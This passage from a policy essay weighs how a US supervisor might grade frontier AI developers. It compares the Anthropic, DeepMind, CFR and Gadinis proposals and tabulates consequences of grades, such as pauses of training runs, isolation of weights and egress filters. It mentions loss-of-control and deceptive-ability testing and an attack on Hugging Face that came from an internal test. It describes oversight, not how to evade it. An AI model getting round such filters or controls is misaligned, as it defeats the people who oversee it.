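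Federal arrangements are voluntary. The White House accord of 29 September commits Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to four layers of control. Each company monitors its models, has an internal team check that the monitoring works, hires an outside auditor or evaluator, and has an independent board committee make sure faults are fixed. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and it doesn't set up a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*). The signatories did agree that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). The administration's Super Intelligence Force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities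 within 120 days of 4 October, or by about 1 February 2027 (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*).

Today, an American developer's own board committee is best placed to attach a consequence to a grade. It could announce in advance that a grade of 3 from the company's evaluator would delay the next release. But the board could cancel that promise, and developers have already weakened several similar pledges.

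### Three proposals for an American supervisor

Anthropic's June 2026 proposal is modelled on aviation. Until then the company had mainly supported laws requiring developers to disclose their tests and incidents, because rules written before anyone knew what form the danger would take might have missed it. The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview persuaded Amodei that the danger was now clear. Under the proposal, qualified third parties would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that presents an unacceptable risk. To limit political favouritism, officials could use this power only for those four risks.

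Power over releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from an internal test. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) also predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its lead.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a different body in July. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to deploy a model in the United States. That requirement would give the body power over developers, much as FINRA can discipline brokers because they must be members to deal with the public. An industry body might also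 hire scarce experts faster than an agency could.

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy accept the FINRA model as reasonable but think its success depends on details Hassabis left open. Companies that pay their own evaluators recreate the incentives that credit-rating agencies had before 2008. A body with early access to every developer's models would also become a prime target for spies. The three propose splitting the body's work so that money from outside the industry pays for defining "safe" and "tested", and AI companies pay only for shared testing equipment.

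Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, objects to any supervisor inside the federal government. Gadinis (2026) explains in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that the Supreme Court's June decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* left every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answerable to the White House. He applies this to Treasury's version of the FINRA plan, under which the supervisor would report to a Treasury official, and to Senator John Thune's proposed office with power to block releases, because the president could dismiss the official in charge of either.

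Gadinis would copy accounting instead. The profession set up an international standards committee in 1973, and the industry controlled it for decades. The SEC refused to recognise the committee's rules until the committee changed. In 2001 the standard-setters became full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and began receiving salaries from an independent foundation. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards. An AI board of this kind would set standards for developers, and auditors would check that developers had met them.

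This proposal answers Hill's complaint about missing rules better than the other two, but it does not supply the power she asked for. Accounting standards matter to American companies because securities law requires listed companies to file audited accounts. An AI standards board would also need a government to make compliance compulsory, and in Washington the enforcer would again be an official whom the president can dismiss. The board would still protect the content of the rules from political pressure, and several governments could enforce the same rules.

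### An illustrative table of consequences

The table shows what each draft grade for governance and risk management could trigger. It assumes a resident team stays at each developer whatever its grade, and that "large" training runs are those above a fixed amount of computing power.

| Consequence | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full inspection | Every 12 months | Every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 3 months | Constant |
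| Release of a highly hazardous model | Notice only | Late tests finished first | Fault repaired and retested first | Supervisor's approval | Banned, and unsafe models withdrawn |
| Large training runs | Notice only | Notice only | Interim limits on a current run; no larger run before the repair | Supervisor's approval to start or continue | Stopped |
| Security | Common minimum | Common minimum | Outside break-in test within 30 days | The same, and fewer staff with access to model weights | Weights isolated under the supervisor's watch |
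| Management | No change | Board told of late items | Board signs a dated repair plan | Supervisor may reject new executives | Supervisor may remove executives |
| Notice to government | Yearly | Yearly | Within 30 days | Within 24 hours | Immediate, with allies told too |

Most entries have a precedent in banking or nuclear power, but American law gives nobody the power to impose most of them on an AI developer.

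| Consequence | Precedent | Power in the United States | Power in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Bank examination cycles (grades 1 to 3); extra NRC inspections (3 to 5) | None; METR's access is voluntary | Commission can test models and demand documents |
| Release | Limits on groups that are not well managed (3 and 4); NRC shutdown order (5) | None | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
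| Training runs | Growth limits on undercapitalised banks (3 and 4); NRC shutdown order (5) | None | Unclear before a model reaches the market |
| Security | Matters requiring attention (3); NRC security inspections (all grades) | California can enforce a developer's own framework, but sets no minimum | Commission can enforce a general duty to secure the riskiest models |
| Management | Agreements to fix faults (3); rejection of executives at troubled banks (4); removal orders against bankers (5) | None | None |
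| Notice | NRC staff's reports to its commissioners (4 and 5) | California and, from January 2027, New York can require reports of incidents | Commission can require reports of incidents and of models above a computing threshold |

The consequences of a 3 all relate to the fault behind the grade, unlike the general incentive that Bergin and Stiroh describe, which also restricts a bank's unrelated activities. Limiting the consequences this way seems better for AI developers at grade 3, because a new supervisor will make mistakes, and a developer wrongly given a 3 would face little more than an unnecessary test.

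### A downgrade in the middle of a training run

Suppose examiners lower Norwell's grade from 2 to 3 on day 40 of a 100-day training run because nobody has tested its outgoing-traffic filter. Testing and repairing the filter will take 15 days. Ashby, a rival training a similar model on the same schedule, keeps its 2.

According to the table, Norwell may continue the run with interim limits. The supervisor might bar the model from using tools that connect to outside systems until the filter has passed its test. If Norwell can first do the parts of training that don't need those tools, the downgrade will have almost no effect on it, and the limit will end by day 55. The rule on release doesn't affect Norwell either, because the repair will be complete weeks before the model is.

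If Norwell can't change the order, it has to pause. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so Norwell would lose little work, but its chips would stand idle. If it rents 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, they cost $4.8 million a day. If it can use half of them for something else, the pause wastes $2.4 million a day, or $36 million in all. The pause is worth the money if the untested filter creates more than about a 1-in-4,000 daily chance of a $10 billion accident. Nobody can estimate such a chance precisely, but an examiner can ask whether the model being trained has the skills to exploit a gap in the filter. A pause makes much more sense for a model learning to hack than for one learning to translate.

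Norwell will also complain about the sales it loses while Ashby releases first. Most of those sales go to Ashby, so a supervisor should not count them in full as a cost of the rule.

Norwell's stronger complaint is that Ashby may have the same fault. Perhaps Ashby's examiners last looked at the filter in January, before its models became more capable. In that case the downgrade would punish Norwell for being inspected more recently. The supervisor should therefore have the resident team at every developer run the same test in the same week, which is practical with a dozen developers. The NRC similarly looked at other reactors of the same type after cracked nozzles turned up at several. If Ashby passes, it has earned its lead by testing its safeguards.

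If the rule exempted runs already under way, a developer that expected a bad inspection would start its largest run the week before. Such a rule would be simpler, though, and would spare Norwell any pause.

### Cliffs and forbearance

The table has a sharp jump, like the one that raised Alder Ford's premium. Moving from 2 to 3 changes little, but at 4 the developer needs approval for every highly hazardous release and every large run. The argument for this jump is that a developer can see it coming, because every route to a 4 in the draft grades involves a missed date or a deliberate choice by its managers. A developer that has tried and failed to finish a difficult repair could ask for more time before the date passes, and the supervisor should have to answer in writing.

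The opposite danger is forbearance, in which supervisors keep postponing action against a troubled firm. Congress responded to this problem in banking by making some consequences automatic. The consequences of a 4 could also be automatic, with any exceptions made in writing and reported to Congress. Similarly, NRC staff need senior approval to depart from the agency's action matrix.

Examiners might then give a 3 to avoid triggering them, just as bank examiners may soften a grade. Factual definitions help because it is hard to dispute whether a date has passed. The supervisor could also separate the team that assigns grades from the officials who grant exceptions, so that examiners need not worry about the consequences. Neither measure would stop a president who wanted a favoured company left alone and could dismiss everyone involved. Gadinis' objection is strongest here. The best available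 reply is that a written exception, unlike quiet pressure on an examiner, leaves evidence for courts, Congress and other governments.

### Capture

Heavier consequences also give developers more reason to win over their supervisor. Hill acknowledged that critics have often accused bank supervisors of growing too close to banks, despite their powers. Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic audits at Berkeley, told CNBC that METR's ties to the leading AI developers, including staff hired from them, are hard to overlook. She credited METR with openness about the terms of its Hugging Face investigation, but those terms let OpenAI decide what METR could examine and publish. She thinks an independent body should decide who is qualified to evaluate, what they may inspect and where their findings go.

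The usual objection to excluding people who have worked at frontier developers is that they are most of the people who understand frontier models, so the rule would leave examiners whom developers could easily mislead. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy also note that this expertise has become concentrated in private companies. A supervisor could hire such people but bar them from examining a former employer for some years. Letting outsiders like METR collect evidence while public officials assign the grade would also help. METR's reputation would suffer if it missed something, and a developer would gain little by winning METR over.

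Raji judges whether an audit is real by whether an adverse finding has consequences. If nothing happens, she calls it "audit washing". If a table listed the consequences of each grade in advance, anyone with access to the grades could apply this test to a supervisor by checking whether those consequences followed.

### Smaller developers

Continuous supervision is expensive, and Hill warned that it may strengthen large companies, which can absorb the cost, and make it harder for small ones to enter the market. If it cost each developer $10 million a year, Anthropic could cover that with about 80 minutes of revenue at its third-quarter rate, while a start-up with $40 million in annual revenue would spend a quarter of that revenue.

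Small firms could be exempt. According to Lawfare, Amodei has repeatedly argued that regulation should burden younger companies less if they are not working at the frontier, and his June proposal applies only above a threshold of computing power. The RAISE Act defines large developers by both revenue and computing power. A supervisor could also charge developers in proportion to revenue, so that the largest paid for most of the system.

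Thresholds can miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply, for example by training it on a larger model's answers. The EU's AI Act deals with this by letting the Commission designate a model as posing a systemic risk even when it falls below the computing threshold. A similar power in the United States would close the gap but leave small companies unsure whether the rules applied to them. The supervisor could reduce that uncertainty by publishing a short test for dangerous abilities that companies can run themselves.

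### Developers abroad

The supervisor can make a foreign developer's access to the market where Norwell sells depend on the foreign developer's grade. The EU's AI Act already covers any provider that puts a model on the European market, wherever the provider is based, and the Federal Reserve grades the American holding companies of foreign banks. But a supervisor has little power over a foreign company that publishes its weights for free, and none over one that only uses its model internally.

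Governments might agree on common grades. Amodei's plan includes coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as possible, and he praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report incidents. But a hotline requires much less cooperation than shared inspection, and Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy doubt that even allies such as Britain and Japan would accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards.

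Foreign competition weakens the case for some measures in the table more than others. Delaying a release loses most of its value unless the domestic model is clearly more capable than those available from abroad. Limits on training runs keep more of their value, because an accident during Norwell's training would harm people whatever its foreign rivals were doing. Security requirements keep the most, and would be worth imposing even if no other country supervised its developers, because a foreign rival that cannot match Norwell's model has the strongest reason to steal it.
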